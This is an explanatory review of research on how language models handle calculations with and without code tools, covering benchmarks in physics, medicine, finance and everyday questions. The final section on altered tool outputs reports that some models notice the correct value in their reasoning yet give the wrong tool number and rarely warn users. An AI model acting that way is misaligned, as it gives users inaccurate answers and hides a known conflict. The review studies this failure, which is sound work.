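The GSM-AB test addresses the same issue for plain arithmetic. Liu and Ran (2026), in *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, created 2,000 word problems for it, 100 for each combination of three to six digits per number and two to six operations. Each problem began as an expression made of additions, subtractions and multiplications. Expressions with two operations have the form (a ∘ b) ∘ c, and those with three have the form (a ∘ b) ∘ (c ∘ d), where each ∘ is one of these operations. A language model then turned the expression into a story in the style of a school textbook.

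Each matched set of problems uses the same operations in the same order at all four number lengths, and only the numbers and the story change. This separates the difficulty of long numbers from the difficulty of combining steps.

Two of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B, solved every problem twice after seeing one worked example, once in words and once as a program in Lean, a programming language that mathematicians use to check proofs. Lean only served as a calculator here and did not check that the program matched the story. The researchers turned off the models' internal thinking, so every step of a solution in words appeared in the visible answer.

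| Right answers out of 100 | 2 operations | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, words, 3 digits | 99 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 97 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, words, 6 digits | 95 | 94 | 88 | 86 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Lean, 6 digits | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, words, 3 digits | 99 | 97 | 89 | 85 | 87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, words, 6 digits | 73 | 58 | 51 | 27 | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, Lean, 6 digits | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 92 |

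Qwen3.5-27B solved 87 six-operation problems in words when the numbers had three digits, but only 21 when they had six digits. The steps to combine were the same, so most of the failures at six digits must come from the arithmetic. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did slightly better in words than in Lean on the six-operation problems with three-digit numbers (97 to 96).

The six-digit scores also fall faster than the compounding formula predicts. Qwen3.5-27B scored 73 out of 100 with two operations, which implies 85% accuracy per operation and a score of 39 out of 100 with six. The scores probably fall faster because the intermediate results get longer. The product of two six-digit numbers can have twelve digits, and the next operation has to use all of them. Numbers that long are well past what the model can multiply reliably in a few written steps.

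Over all 2,000 problems, Lean raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 88.9% to 97.9% and Qwen3.5-27B's from 70.6% to 97.1%. Both models would probably have done better in words with internal thinking turned on, which would have made these gains smaller. But the choice of problems favored working in words. Liu and Ran kept a story only if a language model had solved it correctly in writing, and for problems with three or more operations this was a DeepSeek model. This filter removed problems that such models tend to get wrong in words, and it may partly explain why DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so much better in words than Qwen3.5-27B.

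Liu and Ran also trained three copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the same 1,353 school problems, with solutions in words for one copy, Python for another and Lean for the third. On the 500 six-digit problems, the copies scored 38.4% in words, 95.0% in Python and 94.6% in Lean. From two operations to six, the score fell from 69% to 11% in words, from 100% to 87% in Python and from 98% to 86% in Lean. The choice between Python and Lean made no real difference to the score, but those two copies mostly failed on different problems, and both failed on only 11 of the 500.

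The low scores in words are weak evidence of what an 8-billion-parameter model could do with more tokens. In the main training experiment, which compared words and Lean at three model sizes, Liu and Ran limited written solutions to 256 tokens, far fewer than reasoning models use for a single long multiplication. With so few tokens for a whole problem, a model has to write down most of its products without intermediate steps.

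### What is left after the arithmetic

When a model runs a program, the program does the arithmetic, but the model still has to decide what to calculate. The smallest model in the main experiment, with 0.6 billion parameters, shows how much can still go wrong. These are its results with Lean, averaged over the four digit lengths.

| Operations | Programs that ran | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.3% | 86.5% |
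| 3 | 96.8% | 66.5% |
| 4 | 96.3% | 44.0% |
| 5 | 94.0% | 28.3% |
| 6 | 91.5% | 19.5% |

With six operations, 72% of the programs ran without an error message but returned a wrong number. Liu and Ran don't sort these failures by cause, but a program can subtract two quantities in the wrong order or apply a price to the wrong group of items and still run without an error.

Between two and four operations, this model's accuracy fell by about 21 points per added operation with Lean and 19 with words. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 3 points with Lean and 11 with words. The benefit of code for longer chains therefore depends on whether the model can set up the steps, which the larger model usually could.

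Code can also introduce new failures. On 300 problems from another collection, DeepMind Mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 80.7% with Lean and 85.7% with words. About one in ten of its Lean programs did not run.

Reliability also depends on whether the model writes one program or calls a calculator many times. A program stores its intermediate results, but between separate calls the model has to copy them itself. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested this copying with MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 32-character fingerprint. MD5 takes 64 rounds, each of which updates four numbers of up to ten digits. The model, gpt-oss-120b, had exact tools for every calculation, so it only had to make 196 calls in the right order and carry the four numbers from one call to the next.

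With one provider's service, the model produced a fingerprint in 34 runs, and 21 of these (62%) were exactly right. That is much better than the 14% the compounding formula gives for 99% accuracy per call. But the model produced no fingerprint in another 71 runs, some of which the researchers had aborted during development. The counts are preliminary, and the success rate depends heavily on how those 71 runs are counted.

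Pai and Xian found that none of the failures came from the tools. Most often, the model put the four numbers in the wrong places after a round. Seven of the longer runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, which independent random errors would be very unlikely to produce. The success rate also collapsed when the service deleted the model's earlier reasoning between calls. If a single program had run the whole procedure, the model would not have had to copy numbers from one round to the next.

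Someone still has to copy the final result, and people make mistakes there too. In Davis and Aaronson's other example of combined calculations, graphite burns in a closed cylinder until the oxygen runs out. Solving it requires the volume of the cylinder, the gas law, the share of oxygen in air and the chemistry of two reactions. Their published program gives 11.96 moles of carbon monoxide, but the answer printed above it is 11.86.

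### Shallower reasoning with a tool

Access to code can change how a model approaches a problem as well as how it does arithmetic. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) describes "tool-induced myopia", in which a model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. The model may try many cases instead of proving a claim, or stop as soon as the code returns a plausible number. The term doesn't cover using code for a precise calculation within a complete argument.

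One of their examples asks for the smallest value of

a/(b³ + 4) + b/(c³ + 4) + c/(d³ + 4) + d/(a³ + 4)

when the four numbers are not negative and add up to 4. The answer is 2/3. Without a tool, the model looked for the minimum by calculus and then examined the cases where some of the numbers are zero. With a tool, it tried a few patterns and random samples, never found anything below 2/3, and declared this the minimum. The answer was right, but random samples can't rule out a smaller value that they happened to miss. GPT-4 relied on sampling in the same way in the problem about two points in a huge sphere, where it could not work.

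The researchers gave seven models 1,000 competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient. A code interpreter raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%, and o4-mini improved most, from 45.1% to 64.4%. For problems that a model had solved correctly both with and without the interpreter, they used GPT-5 to judge which solution's reasoning had fewer errors. It picked the one written without the interpreter 52.4% of the time on average.

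The difference is small and did not hold for every model. GPT-5, the judge, picked GPT-4.1-mini's tool-free solutions 58.6% of the time, but it picked Claude Opus 4's solutions with the tool just as often and split almost evenly on o4-mini's. GPT-5 was also one of the seven models tested, so it judged its own solutions.

The gap in quality generally widened as models made more tool calls. Heavy tool use may make reasoning worse, but harder problems probably lead to both more calls and weaker arguments. Grouping solutions by the number of calls can't separate these explanations.

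The kinds of error also changed with the tool. Logical errors became more common in all seven models, and unsupported assumptions in six. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues report that algebra and arithmetic errors became rarer, but their own figures show this for only four of the seven. They also read 70 solutions that their automatic measures had marked as suspicious and found tool-induced myopia in 54% of them. Because these were the most suspicious cases, the share among ordinary solutions is probably much lower.

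For someone who only needs a number, the higher accuracy matters more than the quality of the argument. The argument matters when a person has to check the result or when a search could miss the true answer. When GPT-4.1 was given a one-sentence instruction to treat code results only as helpful hints, GPT-5 preferred GPT-4.1's solutions with the tool 52.7% of the time, up from 45.6%. But accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, which removed most of the benefit of having the tool. Training GPT-4.1 on pairs of good and tool-dependent solutions worked better, raising the preference to 58.2% and accuracy slightly, to 27.6%.

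## How well do current models solve mixed problems from science and everyday life?

In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 research calculations in theoretical physics. A year earlier, the best of five popular models got 63% of a set of everyday questions right, such as what a savings account will hold after 18 months. Both tests mix formulas, constants, units and rounding, as most real calculations do. The gap has more to do with the models and with how the testers ran and marked the tests than with the difficulty of the questions, since research physics is much harder than compound interest.

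### Research calculations in physics

For the 50 problems in *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for the hardest problems they could devise with a known answer that nobody could guess or look up. Some specialists sent unpublished results from their notes. More often, they changed the conditions of a problem from one of their recent papers, so that a solver had to understand and adapt the original calculation. None of the problems is a major open problem, and a leading expert without AI would need about a day or less to solve a typical one. The researchers kept problems that AI could already solve so that the set would be representative.

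GPT-6 Astra solved a problem about an electron moving around a positive charge in a modified version of electromagnetism. The problem gives a charge of 1.602 × 10^-19 coulombs, a mass of 9.109 × 10^-31 kilograms and a length of about 3.4 × 10^-14 metres. The solver must find three time values in attoseconds (10^-18 seconds) to four decimal places. Calculating with numbers this small risks the rounding and exponent errors that affected earlier models. But the problem also provides suggested rescaled units, in which the electron has a mass of 2 and a charge of 0.1, so the solver doesn't have to think of rescaling.

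The models worked as agents, using software that let them write and run scripts. They had up to eight hours for most problems. In one version of the test they could also search the web.

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Web search made little difference, but every model could run scripts in both versions, so the results don't show how well the models would do in text alone. Each model tried each problem only once per version, and a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate as low as 89%. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $2.33 per problem.

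GPT-6 Astra seemed at first to have made several more mistakes. Chandra and colleagues then consulted the contributors and found subtle errors in the human solutions, and GPT-6 Astra's answers matched the corrected ones. This kind of review can miss an error when the model gives the same wrong answer as the contributor. Such a match is unlikely when answers are hard to guess, though some contributors had used AI tools to work out their solutions.

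With web search, GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem, which no model solved. The task is to find an equation that produces a given curve, and the solution depends partly on a play on words in the question.

The weaker models made more ordinary mistakes. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 took formulas from a paper about five-dimensional spacetime and used them unchanged in a four-dimensional problem. Claude Opus 5.5 once used starting values from a related paper instead of those in the question. Running code doesn't prevent such errors.

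### Everyday questions

*The ORCA Benchmark*, by Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, tested five models in October 2025 on 500 questions about subjects such as money, health, building and physics. Each question matches an online calculator made by the company Omni Calculator, and that calculator's output served as the correct answer. Most of the authors work for the company, which therefore has an interest in the result. The benchmark leaves out the most trivial questions.

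| Model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.0% |
| Grok 4 | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.0% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 49.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% |

The testers typed the questions into each company's own interface, using the free version of ChatGPT-5. They don't report whether any model ran code or how long it reasoned. At least one error looks like arithmetic done in text rather than with code. When asked for the odds of matching five of six lottery balls drawn from 76, ChatGPT-5 answered 1 in 401,397. A one-line program would have given the correct figure, 1 in 520,521.

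An answer counted as correct only if it matched every digit that Omni's calculator displayed, although a model that gave too few decimals got one chance to add more. For $50,000 at 5% interest, compounded weekly for 18 months, the correct balance is $53,892.27. DeepSeek V3.2 answered $53,890.45 and ChatGPT-5 answered $53,908.65. Both were marked wrong, though the larger error is only 0.03%.

Rounding and precision accounted for 35% of all errors, calculation mistakes for 33%, wrong formulas for 13%, and wrong assumptions for 12%. Counting the rounding errors as correct would have raised average accuracy from 54% to about 70% and put Grok 4 (77%) ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash (74%).

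Some of the other errors are debatable. The paper's appendix gives seven examples, and in at least four of them the model's answer follows from a reasonable reading of the question or the answer key relies on something the question doesn't state. One question is how much a 35-year-old with $40,000 will have at 67 by saving $500 a month at 7% a year. The answer key gives $1,009,919.76, which is correct if the saver deposits $6,000 at the end of each year, while Grok 4's answer of $1,056,211.38 is correct to the cent if the deposits are made at the start of each year. Neither quite fits the question, since monthly deposits that earn interest as soon as they arrive would give about $1,031,000.

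Another example asks for the stress concentration factor of a metal composite, given four of its elastic properties. This factor describes how much a hole or notch raises the stress around it, but the question mentions neither. ChatGPT-5 replied that the information was insufficient, and the testers marked this as a refusal. The answer key, 1.3924, seems to assume a round hole, for which the standard formula gives 1.3922. Because the question asked for five significant figures, a model that assumed a round hole and calculated correctly would still have been marked wrong.

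These examples are too few to show how many of the 500 keys are doubtful. The scores also come from models that their developers have since replaced, so they are weak evidence of how a current model would score.

### Tasks that need several scientific tools

*SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,780 specialised tools for physics, chemistry, materials science and the life sciences, along with Python and scientific databases. A model might have to look up a molecule, calculate its shape and compare it with others. GPT-5 had the highest success rate of the models tested, completing 41.3% of the 259 tasks with the tools and 32.3% without them.

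| Success rate with tools | Up to 3 steps | 4 to 7 steps | 8 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.8% | 38.4% | 34.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.4% | 36.5% | 20.3% |
| Average of all models | 47.4% | 28.0% | 16.4% |

A task counted as solved only if every part was right, and the average task has 4.4 parts. If the parts were equally hard and independent, GPT-5's 41.3% would correspond to about 82% accuracy on each part. The researchers started with about 5,000 tasks and discarded those on which four leading models averaged more than 50%. About 65% of the remaining tasks include pictures, such as spectra or drawings of molecules, so some failures probably come from misreading an image.

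When a tool returned an error message, the typical model adapted its next action to the message only about a third of the time, and rarely corrected the input that had caused the error. Weaker models often repeated nearly the same request. Qwen3-VL-8B made 16.6 tool calls per task and solved 23.4% of the tasks, while GPT-5 made only 3.4 calls per task. Faulty tools may have caused a few of the failures, since the researchers required a pass rate of only 75% in the tools' automatic tests.

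### Medicine and finance

Doctors use standard formulas to calculate figures such as kidney function or stroke risk from a patient's measurements. MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can do this from a written patient note, using 55 such formulas. Results from equations count as correct if they are within 5% of the reference answer, while scores that add up points must match it exactly.

Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, split medical calculations between two language models and ordinary software. GPT-5.5 wrote a small Python program for each formula in advance. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that they had trained for the task, then picked the required values out of each note, and the program did the calculation. The system got 86.7% of 1,100 cases right, compared with 62.7% for the best method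 of prompting Qwen3-8B directly.

Most of the remaining errors probably came from picking values out of the notes. Qwen3-8B got 97.5% of the values right, and a formula needs about six on average. If the errors were independent, it would get all six right about 86% of the time (0.975^6), which is almost exactly the system's final accuracy.

Remembering the formula can be a bigger obstacle than applying it. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) added the formula to each question, and GLM-4.6V's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. Part of this gain came from showing which version of the formula the test used, since several medical formulas have more than one. GLM-4.6V could run Python with or without the formula, and nobody checked how often it did.

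Models can also read a problem accurately and still get the wrong result. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eleven models identified patients' risk factors for heart disease almost perfectly, but their final risk categories agreed only moderately with those of three cardiologists. Ten of the eleven underestimated the risk more often than they overestimated it, a bias that is especially harmful because it could leave patients untreated.

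In finance, *FinVeriQA* (2026) tested models on the figures people usually want from company accounts, such as profit margins and changes in revenue. Mistral-7B, a small, old model, answered every question with a number but got only 29% right. It reported a 9.44% fall in revenue as a 6.83% rise. Ministral 3 8B, a newer model of similar size, got 72% right. Whenever it got a simple change wrong, it had dropped the minus sign, turning a loss of 11.30 into a gain. Python made no errors on the same calculations.

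Parekh (2026), in *CIFQA*, also left the arithmetic to code and reports 95.5% accuracy on financial questions that require a lot of calculation. Models that answered directly did much worse, even when given the complete formulas and interest rates. On medical questions, by contrast, supplying the formula had helped GLM-4.6V a great deal.

### Why the scores are so far apart

| Test | System | Tools | What counts as right | Score |
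|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | scripts and web search | the expert's numerical answer | 98% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-8B | prepared programs | within 5%, or exact for point scores | 86.7% |
| Herambourg and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | not reported | every displayed digit | 63% |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-5 | 1,780 tools and Python | every part of the task | 41.3% |

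The table's rows differ in several ways at once, so it can't show how much each difference matters. Comparisons within a single test are more informative. On the physics problems, every model had the same kinds of tools, yet GPT-6 Astra solved more than twice as many as GLM 5.3 when both could search the web. The choice of model can therefore make as large a difference as the gap between the physics test and the everyday questions.

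Reasoning time can matter just as much. A higher reasoning setting raised GPT-5's accuracy on long multiplications from 14.2% to 97.8%. Chandra and colleagues ran each model at its highest available reasoning setting, but the everyday questions were asked through ordinary chat interfaces, where a model may answer after little reasoning. ChatGPT-5's score of 49.4% on those questions may therefore be far below what it could achieve with more reasoning.

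Vague wording adds work before the calculation begins. According to Krohn-Grimberghe, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 61.3% on MedCalc-Bench when it could reason at length and run Python. In *MedMCP-Calc* (2026), where the model had to interpret vague requests and find the patient's data in a database, its accuracy was 33.9%. Some models in that test also avoided using the tools they had. Most people's questions are probably closer to these vague requests than to a carefully written physics problem.

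Faulty answer keys also lower scores. They matter more as models improve, because when a model makes few real errors, the key can account for most of the marks it loses. One of the programs used to generate MedCalc-Bench's answer key contained a misspelling of "liver disease", so it gave every patient with the condition zero points for it. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 such faults in the test's programs.

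*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* examined 308 supposed model errors and found that only 19 were real mistakes by the model. It traced 63% of the cases to the benchmarks and most of the rest to grading. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6·P/18. On CMT-Benchmark, which tests the physics of materials, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 87.2% after experts repaired 29 of the 50 questions and removed one.

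On four of the six tests, the physicists audited only questions where every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong, so they could not find wrong answers that had been marked right. Still, they found so many faults that it is risky to treat a low score as a measure of the model alone. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored lower on the university-level problems of *Physics* (2025) than on the research problems, at 90.4% against 98%. Faulty answer keys could explain part of that difference, because Chandra and colleagues had corrected the human errors they found in the research problems.

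### When two models agree

People who doubt a calculated answer often ask a second model the same question. Because models tend to fail on the same questions, agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were unrelated. In the everyday test, the correlation between two models' results ranged from 0.38 to 0.65, where 0 means the results are unrelated and 1 means both models succeed and fail on exactly the same questions.

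The chance that both models are wrong is

P(both wrong) = q₁q₂ + r√(p₁q₁p₂q₂)

where p is each model's chance of being right, q is its chance of being wrong, and r is the correlation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest correlation, 0.65. If their results had been unrelated, DeepSeek V3.2 would have failed on 48% of the questions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got wrong. The formula gives 77%. For the least correlated pair, ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini failed on about 55% of ChatGPT's errors instead of 37%.

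The effect on agreement is largest when both models are usually right. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time and give the same wrong number in a fifth of the cases where both are wrong.

| | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 81% | 85.5% |
| Both models wrong | 1% | 5.5% |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 0.25% | 1.3% |

In the second case, about one in 80 of the answers the models agree on is wrong, compared with one in 400 if their errors were unrelated. Agreement is still useful, since a single model would be wrong one time in 10.

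The one-fifth figure is a guess, because Herambourg and colleagues don't report how often two models gave the same wrong answer. The true share probably depends on the kind of error. Two models that make arithmetic errors in a long multiplication will seldom produce the same wrong number, but two that assume deposits are made at the start of the year will both arrive at $1,056,211.38. Agreement is therefore better evidence against arithmetic errors than against a shared misreading of the question.

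The correlations may also be somewhat inflated, because a doubtful answer key makes several good models fail the same problem. But the physics test shows the same pattern with much stronger models. With web search, GPT-6 Astra solved every problem that any of the other four solved. The other four also missed the one problem it got wrong, though a different answer from one of them might have raised suspicion.

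## Do models notice when a tool returns a wrong number?

A calculator or code interpreter removes most arithmetic errors, but it can return a wrong result without an error message. To test how models respond to these silent errors, researchers secretly alter a tool's result before it reaches the model, then check whether the altered number appears in the model's answer.

The adoption rate is the share of cases in which a model adopts the altered number. Some adoption is unavoidable, since people give models tools for calculations that the models can't do alone. The override rate is stricter because it covers only problems that a model answers correctly without the tool, where adopting the altered number replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

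### Broken calculators in 2024

Sun, Min and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment in *Tools Fail* (2024), using 300 short problems such as 9 × (20 + 7). They put each problem and a calculator's output in a prompt and told five models to refer to that output. To simulate a broken calculator, they changed a digit, inserted or removed digits, or reversed the sign, so the result for (2 + 3) × 5 might be 21, 205 or −25 instead of 25.

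| Model | Best score without a tool | Working calculator | Broken calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 90.3% | 98.3% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 97.7% | 76.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 98.7% | 22.7% |
| Command-R+ | 77.3% | 93.7% | 56.7% |
| Command-R | 63.3% | 86.3% | 16.0% |

The models often copied the wrong result and made up a justification for it. But part of the gap between their scores with the broken calculator and without a tool came from the prompts, because the best scores without a tool came from prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Asking for the same reasoning with the broken calculator raised GPT-3.5's score from 23% to 46%. A short warning that the tool can be wrong and a request to verify its output raised this to 81%.

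The models were better at rejecting a wrong result than at replacing it. In a second test, they only had to accept or reject the calculator's output, which was right half the time. GPT-4 judged 92% of the outputs correctly and GPT-3.5 judged 79%. The warnings made the smaller models reject many correct results as well as wrong ones.

All five models rejected far fewer wrong results when the right answer was above 10^6. Each problem used three numbers, none larger than 1,000, so most answers of that size must be products of all three. Models are bad at such products without a tool, so they would have little to compare the calculator's result against. Sun and colleagues also found that rejection depended more on how many characters of the result were wrong than on how far off the number was.

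### A code tool with altered output

By 2026, models were calling tools themselves. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a tool that runs Python code and asked them to use it for 300 calculations, 50 each of addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers. The models had to give each answer to three decimal places.

Whenever the code ran successfully, the researchers' software replaced every number in its output. It used one of two formulas:

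o′ = s × o × r or o′ = s × o ÷ r, where r = 1 + p/100

Here o is the true output and o′ is the altered one. The factor s is either 1 or −1, so it keeps or reverses the sign, and p sets the size of the error. For the smaller errors, p ranged from 1 to 100, which puts r between 1.01 and 2. The researchers sampled p on a logarithmic scale, so about half of these errors changed the size of the number by 10% or less. For the larger errors, p ranged from 101 to 10,000.

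In one problem, the model must find the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, which is 7.047. If p is 20, r is 1.2, and the model receives 8.456 (7.047 × 1.2), 5.872 (7.047 ÷ 1.2), or one of these numbers with a minus sign. A rough check rules out all four. Since 2.5^7 is about 610 and 2.5^8 is about 1,526, the logarithm must be slightly more than 7.

| Model | Right without the tool | Adoption, smaller errors | Adoption, larger errors | Override, smaller errors |
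|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 93.6% | 60.4% | 54.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.3% | 58.0% | 52.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.2% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.6% | 52.2% | 26.8% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93.1% | 48.8% | 40.1% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.3% | 48.4% | 37.6% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 87.6% | 39.4% | 30.9% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8% | 37.9% | 20.4% | 34.0% |
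| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 87.3% | 23.8% | 7.0% | 20.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.0% | 21.0% | 6.6% | 14.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.4% | 20.4% | 5.8% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 91.1% | 19.2% | 9.8% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.0% | 8.3% | 0.7% | 7.1% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 93.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Average | 85.3% | 35.5% | 24.5% | 33.5% |

On average, the models adopted about a third of the tool's smaller errors, and almost as many on problems they could solve without it. Skill at arithmetic doesn't explain the differences between models. GPT-5.4-nano had the highest adoption rate and Muse Glimmer 30B the lowest, though both solved about 93% of the problems without the tool.

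The prompt told the models to use the tool, and some may have taken this as an instruction to report whatever it returned. If so, the results partly measure how closely the models follow instructions.

### Which errors get through

Half of the altered results had the wrong sign, which made them much easier to spot. Models adopted 14.7% of the smaller errors when the sign was reversed and 56.3% when it was not. The average of 35.5% therefore understates the risk from errors that keep the sign, such as those caused by an outdated exchange rate. Qwen3-30B without reasoning adopted 88.2% of the errors that kept the sign.

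The operation mattered about as much as the sign. The models adopted altered results least often for addition (13.0%) and remainders (15.8%), and more often for division (36.6%), multiplication (42.7%), powers (48.0%) and logarithms (57.1%). In general, they adopted more errors on operations that are harder to do without a tool. GPT-OSS-120B adopted every altered logarithm, including those with the wrong sign and those for problems it solved correctly by itself.

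For powers, eight of the 14 models had adoption rates between 45% and 50%. The simplest explanation is that these models rejected nearly every negative result, because a power of a positive number can't be negative, and accepted nearly everything else. This is an inference, because Yang and colleagues don't break down the results for powers by sign.

The models adopted wrong results less often on word problems. On 871 problems from GSM-Hard, a set of school-style word problems with large numbers, seven of the models adopted 21.5% of the altered results on average, even though every altered number kept its sign. The rates again varied widely between models, from 1.7% to 36.4%. A story may make a wrong number easier to recognise, but these problems also used simpler operations than logarithms and powers.

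Performance fell further when two tools were faulty. In another test, six models had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. When both tools worked, they solved over 98% of the tasks. When both returned altered results, they solved 20% if the first tool was web search and 26% if it was another language model that summarised documents.

### The same number from a user

Yang and colleagues also gave six models the altered calculation results in an ordinary message, as if the user had supplied them. On average, the models adopted 1.8% of these results, compared with 40.2% when the tool returned them. The rate was 3.8% when the number appeared under a heading that labelled it as context. GPT-5.4-mini adopted 48.8% of the altered results from the tool and none from the user.

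These models could work out most of the answers and recognise that the supplied number was wrong, but they often didn't when they had the tool. The comparison doesn't isolate trust in tools, though, because the models had a tool in only one condition. A model without a tool has to do the calculation itself, so it has its own result to compare with the user's number.

Web search showed no such difference: the same six models adopted 75.4% of altered results when they came from the tool and 77.4% when they came from the user. A model can recalculate a logarithm, but it often has no independent way to check a recent fact.

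### Noticing an error without correcting it

Some models wrote down the right value and then gave the wrong one as their answer. The best evidence comes from the two Qwen models with reasoning switched on, because their full reasoning is visible. Qwen3-30B accepted a smaller tool error in 355 runs, and its reasoning mentioned the right value in 259 of them (73.0%). For Qwen3-235B, the share was 64.2%. A mention counted even if the model treated the value as only one possibility, so it doesn't prove that the model had settled on the right answer.

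The reasoning of both models also mentioned some conflict or problem in about nine out of ten of these runs. The reasoning of GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini mentioned the right value in less than 1% of runs, but OpenAI provides only summaries of their reasoning, which may leave such details out.

Only 119 of the 7,520 final answers that contained an altered calculation (1.6%) warned the user about the tool, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 74 of those. But nearly every model made more tool calls when the results were altered than when they were correct, which suggests that many models reacted to the error in some way.

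The models' internal states also differ between correct and altered tool results. Yang and colleagues trained probes to tell the two apart from the state of the network just after the first tool result arrived, using only runs in which the model went on to accept the number. Such probes are usually scored by the chance that they rate a randomly chosen altered result higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the probes scored 0.993 for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.997 for Qwen3-30B and 1.000 for Gemma 4 31B.

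Some of the altered results could be recognised by a reversed sign, so the scores don't show that the models had recognised every small error. The probes also don't show that a model uses this information when it answers. To test that, the researchers pushed the models' internal states further in the direction associated with altered results. A mild push lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption rate from 58% to 45% on 100 new problems and raised its accuracy with altered results from 23% to 29%. A push of the same strength lowered Gemma 4 31B's adoption rate from 28% to 25%, but its accuracy fell from 17% to 7%. A strong push cut Qwen3-30B's accuracy with a working tool from 100% to 10%.

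### When trusting the tool is reasonable

Accepting a tool's number can be sensible even when the model calculated a different one. Suppose a model gets 90% of its calculations right alone, its calculator gets 99.9% right, and their errors are unrelated. Their answers will differ on about 10% of calculations, and the calculator will be right in 99% of those cases, so always using its answer would be a good rule. Experiments that alter the tool's results test only the rare cases in which this rule fails.

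The argument is weaker when a rough estimate can catch the error. A model may easily get the third decimal of a logarithm wrong, but it is much less likely to misjudge whether 2.5^8 is larger than 637.1. If the tool returns 8.456 for 2.5^8, the tool is probably wrong. The argument also gives a model no reason to hide a disagreement, since it can report the calculator's number and add that its own calculation gave a different one.

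### Instructions to check the result

Yang and colleagues tried adding one of three instructions to the prompt. In "Compare", they told the model to compare the result with what it knew or could work out independently. In "Verify", they told it to run a different kind of check if the result conflicted with that knowledge. In "Disclose", they told it to report any conflict to the user and explain which value it used. These are the average adoption rates across six models for the smaller errors.

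| Instruction | All problems | Addition | Logarithms | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | 21.6% | 66.6% | 44.7% |
| Compare | 31.2% | 14.0% | 53.0% | 42.0% |
| Verify | 30.4% | 8.0% | 58.7% | 41.3% |
| Disclose | 38.6% | 20.3% | 66.7% | 45.0% |

The first two instructions cut adoptions by about a quarter, and accuracy with a working tool stayed close to 100%. The proportional reduction was largest for addition, where models least need a tool. The best instruction depended on the model. "Verify" cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate from 60.4% to 31.3%, while "Compare" worked better for GPT-5.4-mini, cutting its rate from 48.8% to 23.7%.

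The tool multiplied everything it printed for a given problem by the same factor, which made its errors harder to check for than many real faults. A model might check the base-2.5 logarithm of 637.1 by having the tool divide log(637.1) by log(2.5). It would get 8.456 again, which would seem to confirm the wrong answer. Asking for 2 + 2 would have exposed the fault, since the tool would have returned 4.8.

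The researchers' tests of reliability labels and further model training covered only web search. Labelling search results as unreliable lowered adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%, and the training produced small or inconsistent gains.

### What stronger models do

The 14 models in the calculation test were mostly small or inexpensive. Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, but only with web search. On 90 factual questions, these models adopted 49% to 59% of the altered results. This is weak evidence about calculation, because the smaller models treated facts and numbers very differently when a user supplied them.

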